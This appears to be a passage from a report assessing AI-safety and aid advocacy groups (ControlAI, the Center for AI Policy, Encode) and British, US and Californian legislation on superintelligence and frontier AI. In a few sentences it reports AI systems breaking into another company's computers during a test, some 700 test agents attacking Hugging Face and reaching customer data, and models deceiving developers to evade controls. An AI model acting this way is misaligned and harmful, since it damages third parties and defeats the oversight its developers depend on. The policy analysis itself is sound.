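| Enforce Malawi's paint standards | Most local brands contained too much lead | Add a lead test to existing checks | The regulator, once it saw the results |
| Raise tobacco taxes | Smoking kills | A higher rate | Health ministries, but often not finance ministries |
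| Benchmark aid against cash | Agencies rarely compare projects | Unclear for much of the budget | Some economists and officials, few ministers |
| Give the poorest countries more of the aid budget | Aid also goes to better-off countries | A higher percentage | Two Dutch parties |

The tobacco campaigns met the first two conditions and still struggled, so the third seems to matter a lot. It can also change with events. Sri Lanka's government wanted higher alcohol taxes once it ran short of money, and a charity that had given up a year earlier would have missed its chance. The conditions come from one founder's hindsight and are more useful for choosing a first campaign than for permanently ruling others out.

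In April 2026 Charity Entrepreneurship recommended aid advocacy again, this time through its track for specialist founders. It listed Japan, Spain, Italy, South Korea and New Zealand among at least ten promising countries, and estimated that even one early policy win could avert DALYs for $60 to $314 each. It cited Pour Demain, Langsikt and Results Canada as evidence that progress was possible, but did not describe what they had achieved.

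The incubator drew what it called a "clear" lesson from the post-mortem, that CEAP's founders were outsiders without relationships in the agencies they wanted to influence. Bonde's own account gives inexperience as only one of several causes. The incubator now wanted someone who had spent years in or close to a government aid agency, had seen how it makes funding decisions and knew the people who make them, and it expected to pair this person with a generalist. Charity Entrepreneurship's page on the idea, *Effective Foreign Aid Advocacy*, warns that two generalists are unlikely to succeed. It also asks for resilience, skill in policy advocacy and, for work with conservative audiences, contacts among right-leaning politicians who could become the allies CEAP never found.

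These requirements address CEAP's lack of experience and contacts, but not the breadth of its mission. According to the same page, the new founders will have to identify the specific policy asks themselves.

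## ControlAI: cold outreach to British lawmakers

The founders of the Center for Effective Aid Policy gained access to several parliaments but then struggled to find anything specific to ask for. ControlAI, a nonprofit with an even larger mission, began by asking lawmakers to sign a short statement, which any of them could do in a minute. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wants governments to prevent the development of *superintelligence*, meaning AI that is far more capable than people and that its makers might be unable to control.

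ControlAI ran short campaigns on a British AI summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes before adopting what it calls the Direct Institutional Plan. Under the plan, staff draft policies against superintelligence, explain the danger to everyone involved in democratic decisions, from lawmakers to journalists, and ask each of them to take a public position.

### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI's staff had no contacts in Parliament when they began briefing its members in September 2024. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025), an economist who leads the British work, describes first looking for lawmakers already interested in AI, which was slow. Writing to everyone worked better than expected. Advisers kept sending polite reminders to people who had not replied, and some recipients thanked them for it. Cold emails had also worked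 for LEEP in Malawi, but LEEP was writing to officials who could grant its request themselves, whereas a backbench MP cannot make a law alone.

A briefing takes about 45 minutes, usually with two people from ControlAI. At least four in five of the lawmakers knew AI mainly from occasional use of chatbots such as ChatGPT. An MP has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff, so hardly anyone in these offices had time to read about AI. Several lawmakers said they usually heard about AI from technology firms.

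The advisers begin by handing the lawmaker a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They let the lawmaker read the list of signatories instead of opening with their own assertion that AI could kill everyone. Then they explain that engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and cannot fully predict what these systems will do. They also bring polls, and press articles that the lawmaker can keep. When some lawmakers object that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors, the advisers answer that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, give the same warning.

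At the end they ask the lawmaker to sign ControlAI's statement, the same four sentences for everybody. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for action on extinction risk. They agree that specialised AI brings benefits but that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and they call on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Signatories therefore don't have to say that AI could cause extinction, only that eminent people have warned of it, and the text does not mention a ban.

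ControlAI showed this text to several MPs and parliamentary staffers, who predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits to sometimes believing them in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. ControlAI kept the word because it was central to the message and a few early opinions seemed too little evidence to justify dropping it.

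After the signature, the advisers ask for public statements, such as a speech or a newspaper article, and then for parliamentary action, such as an amendment. They learned to mention these steps early after one lawmaker interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

### How the list grew

By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, and ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. The signatories included 93 members of the Westminster Parliament, split almost equally between MPs and peers. The other 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which have no vote on laws made at Westminster. ControlAI had 9 to 15 employees over this period, about three of whom worked on outreach to British lawmakers. These figures come from lgonza and a co-author's 2026 comparison of ControlAI with other British campaigns.

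About 48.5% of the lawmakers who had not signed before meeting ControlAI did so afterwards. In mid-May 2025, when García Martínez had briefed just over 70 lawmakers, the share was one in three. If ControlAI counted the same way both times, roughly 60% of those it met in the following year signed. The 48.5% excludes people who signed by email or before their meeting began. There seem to have been quite a few of them, because 160 meetings at that rate would produce only about 78 signatures.

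The first ten supporters were the hardest to get, according to García Martínez, because nobody wanted to go first. The list then grew steadily to about 40 or 50, one briefing after another. After that, supporters began introducing ControlAI to their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and MPs were more willing to join when they saw people they trusted on the list. More constituents were also writing to their MPs. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which may have brought in five to ten supporters directly. That would be at least a thousand emails per supporter, compared with two or three briefings per supporter, though an email costs ControlAI almost nothing.

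García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". The higher success rate in meetings fits this, but lawmakers were signing no faster than before, and perhaps a little more slowly. ControlAI passed 100 supporters around the end of 2025, about a year after systematic outreach began, and added roughly 25 in the next four months. The lawmakers who were easiest to persuade may already have signed. The three advisers were also asking existing supporters for speeches and amendments by then, which presumably left less time for recruiting.

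### Eight other British campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures was a lot, lgonza and the co-author picked eight well-known and fairly successful campaigns that differed in method, size and subject. Two are poor comparisons, because the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected pledges from local councillors and Greenpeace collected them from voters. Of the rest, Zero Hour was the closest to ControlAI. It is a small group that asks lawmakers to back a climate and nature bill. The People's Pledge campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on EU membership. Friends of the Earth ran the Big Ask, which led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. The charity Results UK has worked with parliamentary groups on international development since 1986.

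The last column of the table follows from the other figures.

| Campaign | Request to lawmakers | Names | Time | Staff working on lawmakers | Names per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Sign a statement on superintelligence | 125 | 16 months | about 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | Back a particular bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | Back a referendum | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
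| The Big Ask | Sign a parliamentary motion | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Results UK | Join a parliamentary group | 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 1–2 |

In the comparison, ControlAI recruited about 94 lawmakers a year, and only the People's Pledge and the Big Ask matched that speed. ControlAI also started with fewer advantages. It had no insiders among its founders, no celebrity supporters and no public movement behind it, and its subject was new to Parliament. The People's Pledge had Boris Johnson's signature within ten days, and polls already showed 61% support for a referendum.

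ControlAI's lead is less certain than this suggests. If Zero Hour had only one person working on Parliament, it recruited more lawmakers per employee than ControlAI did. Zero Hour also recruited 192 MPs in five and a half years, or about 35 a year, which is about the same as ControlAI's rate for MPs. ControlAI's overall rate is higher because of peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Counting from its first briefings in September 2024 instead of December would lower that rate from 94 lawmakers a year to about 75.

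The endorsements also differ in weight. An MP who signs a parliamentary motion only adds a name to a list, and joining a parliamentary group does not commit anyone to a position. The comparison rated ControlAI's request as a high commitment because the subject was unfamiliar and somewhat controversial. It gave Zero Hour's request the same rating, although backing a bill with a published text is more specific than calling for "binding regulation".

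Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also commented on their draft. They disclosed all this and invited criticism. Comparing ControlAI with successful campaigns set a demanding standard, but it left out campaigns that collected plenty of signatures and then achieved nothing, which donors would most want to know about. They concluded that ControlAI's outreach is probably among the most cost-effective things to fund for anyone worried about extinction from AI. The comparison doesn't support a claim that strong, because it covers only recruitment and includes no costs. The authors also noted that the two campaigns that went on to change the law or the constitution had organised large numbers of voters as well as lawmakers.

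### Debates, an amendment and a bill

In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on the subject. In the first, one peer asked the government to acknowledge the threat of extinction, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and champion an international ban, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Systems Risks*. In the second, on an international agreement, a speaker cited the chemical weapons treaty as a precedent. In early February a minister told the Lords that the government would legislate "where necessary", but carefully and without stifling innovation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026). Debates put ministers' answers on record but don't oblige the government to act.

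On 18 March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, tabled new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the government's cyber security bill, with advice from ControlAI. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The clause would have allowed regulations giving a minister the power to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised an important computer network, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that it posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale harm to human life. The full text, in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would also have required data centres to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. The minister would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament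 within seven days, and firms could have challenged enforcement measures in the High Court.

NC12 reached the Commons on 16 June in a large group of amendments, but MPs never voted on it. They rejected the three amendments they did vote on, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and then passed the bill. In July, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel urged the Lords to take up the shutdown power in the autumn.

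Sobel also announced a more ambitious bill, which ControlAI had drafted, and introduced it on 8 September. It would ban the development and use of superintelligence in Britain, with fines or prison for offenders. It would also restrict work that leads towards superintelligence and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that backbench bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support. On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The Commons scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November.

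*Burnham* (Self, 2026) reported that on 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and that countries should agree to always keep humans in control of it. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to reach a deal on AI that year. The September letter had asked him to use the G20 chairmanship to seek an international agreement, so on this point his position had moved close to ControlAI's. But his call for human control was much less specific than a ban.

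It is hard to tell how much ControlAI contributed to this. Its staff had briefed the Prime Minister's office, but under Burnham's predecessor. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its AI systems had broken into another company's computers during a test. Burnham mentioned evidence that AI had helped in a cyberattack on a British ministry the week before he spoke, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). After such events, a prime minister might well have said the same without any campaign. It is easier to credit ControlAI with the bill, which it wrote, and the letter, which it published. In the terms used for LEEP, ControlAI has many intermediate results in Britain but no policy win.

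### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has tried the same approach abroad with even fewer people. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and a parliamentary inquiry into AI heard evidence from Andrea Miotti and the physicist Max Tegmark, among others. ControlAI also had one employee in Germany. Miotti (2026) reports that the number of lawmakers briefed in the two countries rose from about 50 to over 100 in two months. In the United States, the equivalent of just over one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 congressional offices, in about nine months.

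Miotti takes these numbers as evidence that the method works across borders. They show that lawmakers in other countries will accept a meeting, and the Canadian hearings are an intermediate result comparable to the debates in the Lords. But a briefing is an earlier step than a signature, and most of the American meetings were with staff.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). ControlAI says it is working with legislators in several countries on such bans, but there is no public evidence that its briefings led to this one. The bill has little chance of passing in a Republican-majority Congress.

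### What a signature is worth

ControlAI justifies collecting signatures by arguing that awareness has to come before law. Preventing superintelligence would require many years of spending and diplomatic effort from governments, and Miotti argues that they will not commit to this unless they understand the danger. García Martínez adds that lawmakers also need to know that their colleagues are worried, since few will take up an odd-sounding cause alone. A public list of names shows them this, even if the statement itself changes nothing.

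A reader who replied to *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, an essay defending ControlAI's approach, doubted that the list meant much. When it had 112 names, the reader counted only 35 of the 650 MPs on it. The reader searched the web for five of them and found one speech about superintelligence. The others had said nothing about AI or had talked about deepfakes and the environmental effects of data centres. Since 33 MPs had recently supported a motion about the dangers of chatbots, the reader suspected that about as many would support any text critical of AI. Better evidence would be MPs who made the loss of control over AI one of their main concerns.

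Five MPs are too few to settle the matter, but a larger count supports the same conclusion. The 2026 comparison credits ControlAI's briefings with 20 public statements about extinction risk, so at most about one in six signatories had made one. The September letter is better evidence in ControlAI's favour, because more than 70 lawmakers asked the Prime Minister for an outright ban that the government opposed, a considerably bigger step than signing the original statement.

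Another reader commented that a little information is enough to get gestures from lawmakers, but that they must be deeply convinced before they pass laws that cost companies a great deal of money. The essay's author replied that the aim is a sequence of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. British lawmakers have progressed from a statement to an amendment to a bill, but so far the sequence has stopped wherever the government had to agree.

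The essay accuses other AI policy organisations of avoiding the word "extinction" because they thought politicians would not listen. The 125 signatures are strong evidence that some politicians will, but they don't show that the word helped. ControlAI gave everyone the same text, so nobody knows how many lawmakers would have signed a milder one, or whether they would have done more afterwards. García Martínez also argues that using the word is honest because it reflects what leading experts say about the risk.

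The public may respond differently. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, with 14 points on an index where environmental harm scored 100. Participants did not get a 45-minute briefing with an adviser and a list of Nobel laureates, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of briefings. It is more relevant to ControlAI's mass emails and to any later attempt to organise voters as the Big Ask did.

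Some people who share ControlAI's fears still object to prohibition. One of the essay's readers worried that enforcing it would require governments to control hardware, software and perhaps private communications. Others would rather strengthen the government's AI Security Institute and improve testing of new models. They see no proof that ControlAI's strategy works better. Sobel can cite Geoffrey Irving, until recently the institute's chief scientist, who thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet.

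A ban also has to define what it prohibits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the American bill would prohibit. Sobel's bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can evade or disable "relevant human authorities". A regulator would have to judge what an AI system could do, ideally before a company had finished building it, which a limit on lead in paint does not require.

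## Center for AI Policy: a licensing bill in the US Congress

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress from 2023 to 2025 for a law requiring companies to get a permit before releasing an advanced AI system, whereas ControlAI wants governments to ban superintelligence. CAIP's staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices in just under two years, but nothing they asked for had become law when the organization ran out of money. Its director was still asking donors to fund another year, unlike the founder of the Center for Effective Aid Policy, who closed that charity after losing faith in its work.

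### From volunteers to professional lobbyists

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in June 2023. Their leader, Thomas Larsen, was a former technical AI safety researcher, according to a CAIP hiring notice from that autumn. They wanted to give the government a "stop button", a federal authority that could track AI chips, license the most advanced systems and halt development in an emergency.

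Licensing was a fairly mainstream idea at the time. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly advocated it in 2023. But Jason Green-Lowe, who became CAIP's executive director, thinks advocates had already missed their best chance that spring, when warnings from scientists and company heads alarmed Congress and nobody had a concrete policy to offer. CAIP announced its first draft bill in April 2024, ten months after it started.

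By then much of the original team had gone. Larsen left that spring, and Green-Lowe, a former product safety lawyer hired to write legislation, also had to manage the staff, recruit and raise money. CAIP gradually replaced its volunteers with professionals, including three people with at least ten years' experience each on Capitol Hill. It reached its full size of ten only in January 2025, and averaged about six full-time staff over the time it operated.

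CAIP had held around 80 meetings by April 2024, so it held about 325 in the next thirteen months, or 25 a month. Green-Lowe wrote that his team met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate for half an hour about once a quarter. At that rate, it could have met about 75 people each quarter, which might cover the most relevant offices and committees but not all 535 members. Many staffers had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe. To meet more of them, CAIP held panels on subjects they already followed, such as AI and music, and in February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to the Capitol to demonstrate the risks of AI.

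### Permits, audits and emergency powers

CAIP's main proposal was a model bill, a complete draft that any member of Congress could introduce or borrow from. The first version was the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024). To appeal to Republicans, CAIP rewrote it as the *Responsible AI Act (RAIA)* (2025), which kept the same main parts but gave more work to private auditors and less to a government agency.

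Before releasing one of the most advanced models, a company would have had to pay an independent auditor to examine it. A small new federal office would then have checked whether the audit was accurate and complete, and could have blocked the release if it was not satisfied. Some developers already hired outside evaluators, but Green-Lowe argued that these evaluators had little bargaining power because developers did not need them. Many had to test a preview version, often in a hurry. If the law required a satisfactory audit, an auditor could insist on seeing the real model.

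The bill's other provisions dealt with what an audit might miss. The largest data centres would have had to meet minimum security standards and know who their customers were, and wholesalers would have had to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. After a catastrophe, the courts could have held the developer, the maker of an add-on and the user jointly liable, so that a developer could not avoid paying damages by leaving them to a partner with no money. Private groups could have sued only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage.

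The bill would also have let officials act immediately if an AI system was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control. Green-Lowe thought that without such a law, the government might hesitate in an emergency because nobody knew what was legal, or overreact, for example by nationalising the whole industry.

Neil Chilson objected in Reason magazine that the bill would make every open-source project track its users and that the emergency powers could last six months. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe called the first claim false and said that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Others who discussed CAIP's proposals online expected them to create a powerful, opaque agency that industry would eventually capture. One commenter also thought that announcing a bill with no sponsor in Congress might make its ideas look more marginal.

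A lighter bill would have met some of these objections, but Green-Lowe thought this one was already as strong as CAIP could make it without losing its audience. Staffers responded to talk of a ban or a pause with "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", but invited CAIP back when it talked about mandatory audits. ControlAI's experience in Britain seems to contradict this, but the statement that lawmakers signed there was short and didn't mention a ban. CAIP was asking congressional offices to oppose some of the country's richest companies over a detailed law when, by Green-Lowe's account, Congress was barely willing to discuss any binding duty on AI developers.

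### The smaller requests

CAIP also had more modest aims than licensing. Its 2025 plan focused on protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, improving cybersecurity and planning for frontier models, with a separate draft bill for each. A congressional office could support one of these bills without endorsing a licensing system. California's legislature acted on some of the same issues in SB 53.

Besides its own drafts, CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA, so that a terrorist could not order a weapon designed with AI. Green-Lowe was dismayed that no other group had endorsed such a cheap and fairly uncontroversial bill, and he feared that members of Congress would take the lack of endorsements as a sign that experts did not care.

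Three senior offices accepted CAIP's edits to their own bills, for example to strengthen a safety office or protect its officials' financial independence. None of the three bills passed. At the invitation of several offices, CAIP then submitted fifteen proposals for the defence and spending bills that Congress has to pass every year.

These smaller efforts look more like LEEP's work than the licensing bill does, because the request is specific, the office already wants to act, and the advocate supplies expertise it lacks. But Green-Lowe made them a second priority. He reasoned that bills with broad support would probably pass once Congress had time for them, and that other organisations were better placed to help, while few others would openly ask for mandatory safety rules.

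### Why the money ran out

In May 2025 Green-Lowe announced that CAIP would have to close within 30 days unless donors provided more money. It needed $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000, enough for little more than a month. It had closed by September.

A year earlier, donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour call, and Green-Lowe had hired staff on the estimate that finding a new employee took 80 hours and raising that person's salary took one. In 2025 funding fell by more than half, and Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several other funders turned CAIP down. Green-Lowe wrote that none gave him a specific criticism. Some said that other projects looked more promising or that politics no longer seemed an effective route to AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a good use of money.

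Green-Lowe blamed the funders' backgrounds. He counted nearly four researchers for every political expert on their staff and concluded that they favoured research because they understood it better. His count may be right, but the funders' backgrounds don't explain why the same group had been so generous in 2024, or why other advocacy organisations kept their funding.

CAIP's leadership had changed. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than expected, doubted that CAIP could succeed in the short time before superintelligence arrived, and preferred research and writing. Green-Lowe later agreed with a reader that funders had relied far too heavily on Larsen's departure. The departure was still relevant because a founder who knew the work from the inside had judged that it would probably not succeed in time. Green-Lowe also thought CAIP would most likely fail, but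 believed the stakes justified trying.

A September 2025 post-mortem by a member of CAIP's policy team divided the blame more evenly. The author agreed that funders set too high a bar for advocacy, but reported that CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff also disagreed about the organization's direction, and two founding members left early. The author at first gave these mistakes less weight, but changed their mind after people who knew the funders said that CAIP was mostly to blame for its troubles.

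The funders said very little in public. Green-Lowe sent five of them a draft of his criticism, and some corrected factual errors without answering the main charge. One major donor had told him that it judged advocacy by estimating how much good a law would do if it passed, then asking how close the law had come to passing. Green-Lowe replied that CAIP's laws were less likely to pass but would do much more good. His reply is logically sound but hard to use. If the licensing bill would do fifty times as much good as a whistleblower law with a 10% chance of passing, it is the better choice as long as its own chance is above 0.2%. But a donor can't tell from friendly meetings, however many there are, whether the chance is 0.2% or 0.02%.

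Individual donors had to decide how to interpret the funders' silence. One reader of the appeal warned that when every large funder has declined, there is usually a reason, which funders seldom publish. Another found CAIP's achievements hard to verify and thought it should have reported on its work long before asking strangers for $1.6 million. Green-Lowe answered that CAIP published a weekly newsletter, sent donors a detailed annual report and would gladly have taken them to meetings.

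Bad press may also have made donors cautious. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) linked most of the city's new AI policy groups to billionaires who supported effective altruism. Green-Lowe believed that CAIP had since helped to improve the coverage. A reviewer of the post-mortem offered the simpler explanation that journalists had noticed how much more influence the technology companies had.

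### What two years can show

A Congress lasts two years, and any bill not passed by the end dies. CAIP published its first bill nine months before the end of a Congress that passed unusually few laws, and its second about a month before its money was due to run out. Neither version had a full Congress to find a sponsor and go through committee. Even the successful American campaign for health care reform took a decade or more to prepare. The lack of an AI licensing law by mid-2025 is therefore very weak evidence that CAIP did its job badly.

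That doesn't mean donors should have kept funding CAIP. Green-Lowe expected a strong law only after a mass movement had formed or a disaster had changed Congress's mind, and wanted to have a tested plan and trusted contacts ready by then. This theory is sensible, but it could be used to excuse any number of years without a result, so donors needed another way to judge CAIP.

| Kind of result | CAIP's record by May 2025 | What it shows |
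|---|---|---|
| Access | 406 meetings, many of them repeat visits to senior staff | Offices would listen |
| Public credit | Three offices quoted CAIP when announcing bills | Its support was worth having |
| Changes to other bills | Three offices accepted edits | Real influence, but on bills that died |
| Annual defence and spending bills | Fifteen proposals submitted | Nothing yet |
| Its own bill | Two versions, no announced sponsor | Nobody in Congress would put their name to it |

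Meetings are the weakest evidence among these results, because Green-Lowe himself observed that even unwelcome groups can usually get one or two. The accepted edits are much better evidence. CAIP couldn't name the offices in public because of Washington etiquette, but a funder could have asked to speak to them in confidence. If two of the three offices had confirmed that CAIP improved their text, the funder would have had a good reason to pay for another year of the smaller work, but little reason to expect a licensing law. Before expecting a law, a donor might reasonably have wanted at least one member of Congress willing to introduce part of the bill.

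Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, so seven more months of funding, about $930,000, would probably have shown whether any language from CAIP's fifteen proposals made it into the final bill. A donor could have agreed in advance to continue funding CAIP after that only if some did.

CAIP was expensive for a new charity, though not for a Washington lobbying group. Employing six people for two years at its 2025 cost per employee would have cost just under $2 million, or nearly $5,000 per congressional meeting if the whole amount is attributed to meetings. Ten years at its final budget would cost $16 million, two-thirds of what Meta alone spent on lobbying in 2024. Green-Lowe saw no good way to shrink CAIP, because he had only two lobbyists and congressional offices kept asking them questions that needed a policy expert or an organiser to answer. A group that needs at least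 ten people to operate is poorly suited to the small first grant and quick test that LEEP started with.

Another full year of funding would have kept CAIP open until the end of May 2026. The White House issued an executive order on AI on 1 June, and OpenAI published a plan for a federal law the next day, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). At about the same time, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would, among other things, give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in law and its own funding, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. On 12 June the administration used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public.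 The legal research group LawAI called this a de facto licensing regime and pressed for a proper federal framework.

This was close to the situation Green-Lowe had described, in which officials improvise because Congress has not told them what they may do. CAIP had spent two years drafting a bill and building contacts for such a moment, and missed it by about a year. Its staff might have improved the draft act, or the drafters might have ignored them, as Congress had largely ignored the licensing bill. A donor in May 2025 could not have known that the opportunity would come so soon.

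## Encode and Secure AI Project: frontier AI laws in US states

In the summer of 2025, the Center for AI Policy was running out of money in Washington. Two other small nonprofits, Encode and Secure AI Project, were sponsoring SB 53, a California bill that required far less of AI companies. It became law that September, and New York and Illinois passed their own frontier AI laws within ten months. These laws are policy wins, but SB 53 lets each company decide what counts as safe enough.

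### Two sponsors and a senator

Sneha Revanur founded Encode, originally called Encode Justice, in 2020 while she was still in high school. She was a generalist founder with no earlier career. By August 2026 Encode listed ten staff on its website, as many as the Center for AI Policy had at its largest. Seven were in Washington and one was in Sacramento, California's capital. The staff included a general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and a second policy lawyer, so generalists no longer drafted Encode's bills. Thomas Woodside co-founded Secure AI Project and was its senior policy adviser during the campaign for SB 53.

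In California, a *sponsor organisation* is an outside group that formally backs a bill and helps its author draft and pass it, typically by suggesting wording, recruiting supporters, finding witnesses for hearings and helping to answer opponents. Only a legislator can introduce a bill, and SB 53's author was Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. When Wiener announced the bill's main provisions in July 2025, a press release from Encode AI (2025) carried endorsements from the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, from Common Sense Media, and from the head of an AI start-up.

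The Center for AI Policy's main difficulty was finding a legislator to introduce its bill. Encode and Secure AI Project avoided this problem because their bill's author had already carried one AI safety bill through the legislature and wanted to try again.

### From safety duties to published promises

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Encode also co-sponsored, was much more demanding. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a powerful model, keep the ability to shut the model down, and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, with outside auditors checking the work. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee developers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

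Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He agreed that "safety protocols must be adopted", but wanted rules based on better evidence about where AI systems were heading. He then convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. SB 53 was still a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, Wiener expanded it to include the experts' transparency proposals.

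SB 1047 would have required developers to make their models reasonably safe, whereas SB 53 requires them to publish how they manage risk and then follow what they published. A large developer's framework must cover how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does next, how it protects the model from theft, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The company sets its own thresholds for danger and must review the framework every year. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

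The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger.

### What the late amendments gave up

The legislature narrowed SB 53 considerably between July and September 2025 to answer its opponents. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, written two days before the legislature finished work on the bill that session, lists the changes. The table shows the most important ones.

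| Provision | Earlier version | Final version | What the supporters lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None | An independent check that companies follow their frameworks |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Much of the financial deterrent |
| Revenue at which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million | Frameworks from mid-sized developers |
| Loss of control that a developer must report | If it causes death, injury or damage to property | If it causes death or injury | Early warning from less serious incidents |
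| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries for the state | Public scrutiny of models before release |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees whose job concerns critical safety risks | Reports from contractors and most other staff |
| False statements about risk | Prohibited | Allowed if reasonable and made in good faith | Cases that are easy to prove |
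| Changing which companies the law covers | The attorney general could do it by regulation | A state department advises and the legislature decides | A quick way to keep up with the technology |

The amendments also strengthened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 casualties to more than 50. They stopped cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, but this was a small concession for the sponsors because few cities were likely to try.

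The cut in the penalty was a smaller concession than it sounds, because even the earlier figure was modest. For a company that only just qualifies as a large developer, a $10 million fine is 2% of annual revenue and a $1 million fine is 0.2%. For the biggest companies, either would be trivial. The law was always going to depend more on embarrassment and the threat of wider legal trouble than on its own fines.

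Dropping the audits was more serious, because it left no outsider with a right to inspect the company. Removing contractors made this worse, since companies often hire outside specialists to test a model before release, and these specialists may be the first to notice that a company is ignoring its own framework.

The narrower definition of an incident soon mattered. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. The agents reached five customer datasets, but nobody was hurt. Under the July 2025 wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack as a loss of control that damaged property. Under the enacted wording, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI may still have had a duty to report under a separate heading, which covers models that deceive their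 developer to get around its controls. That heading applies only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is open to dispute.

It is hard to say which concessions the sponsors needed to make. They had the votes, since the Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 to 0 and the Assembly committee had approved a version by 10 to 0. Newsom's signature was uncertain because he had vetoed the previous bill under heavy pressure from industry. The sponsors could not know how much he would accept, and a second veto would have delayed them by at least another year. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

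### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. The law firm O'Melveny described the two as similar in approach. Both laws require the largest developers to be open about their safety measures, but the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

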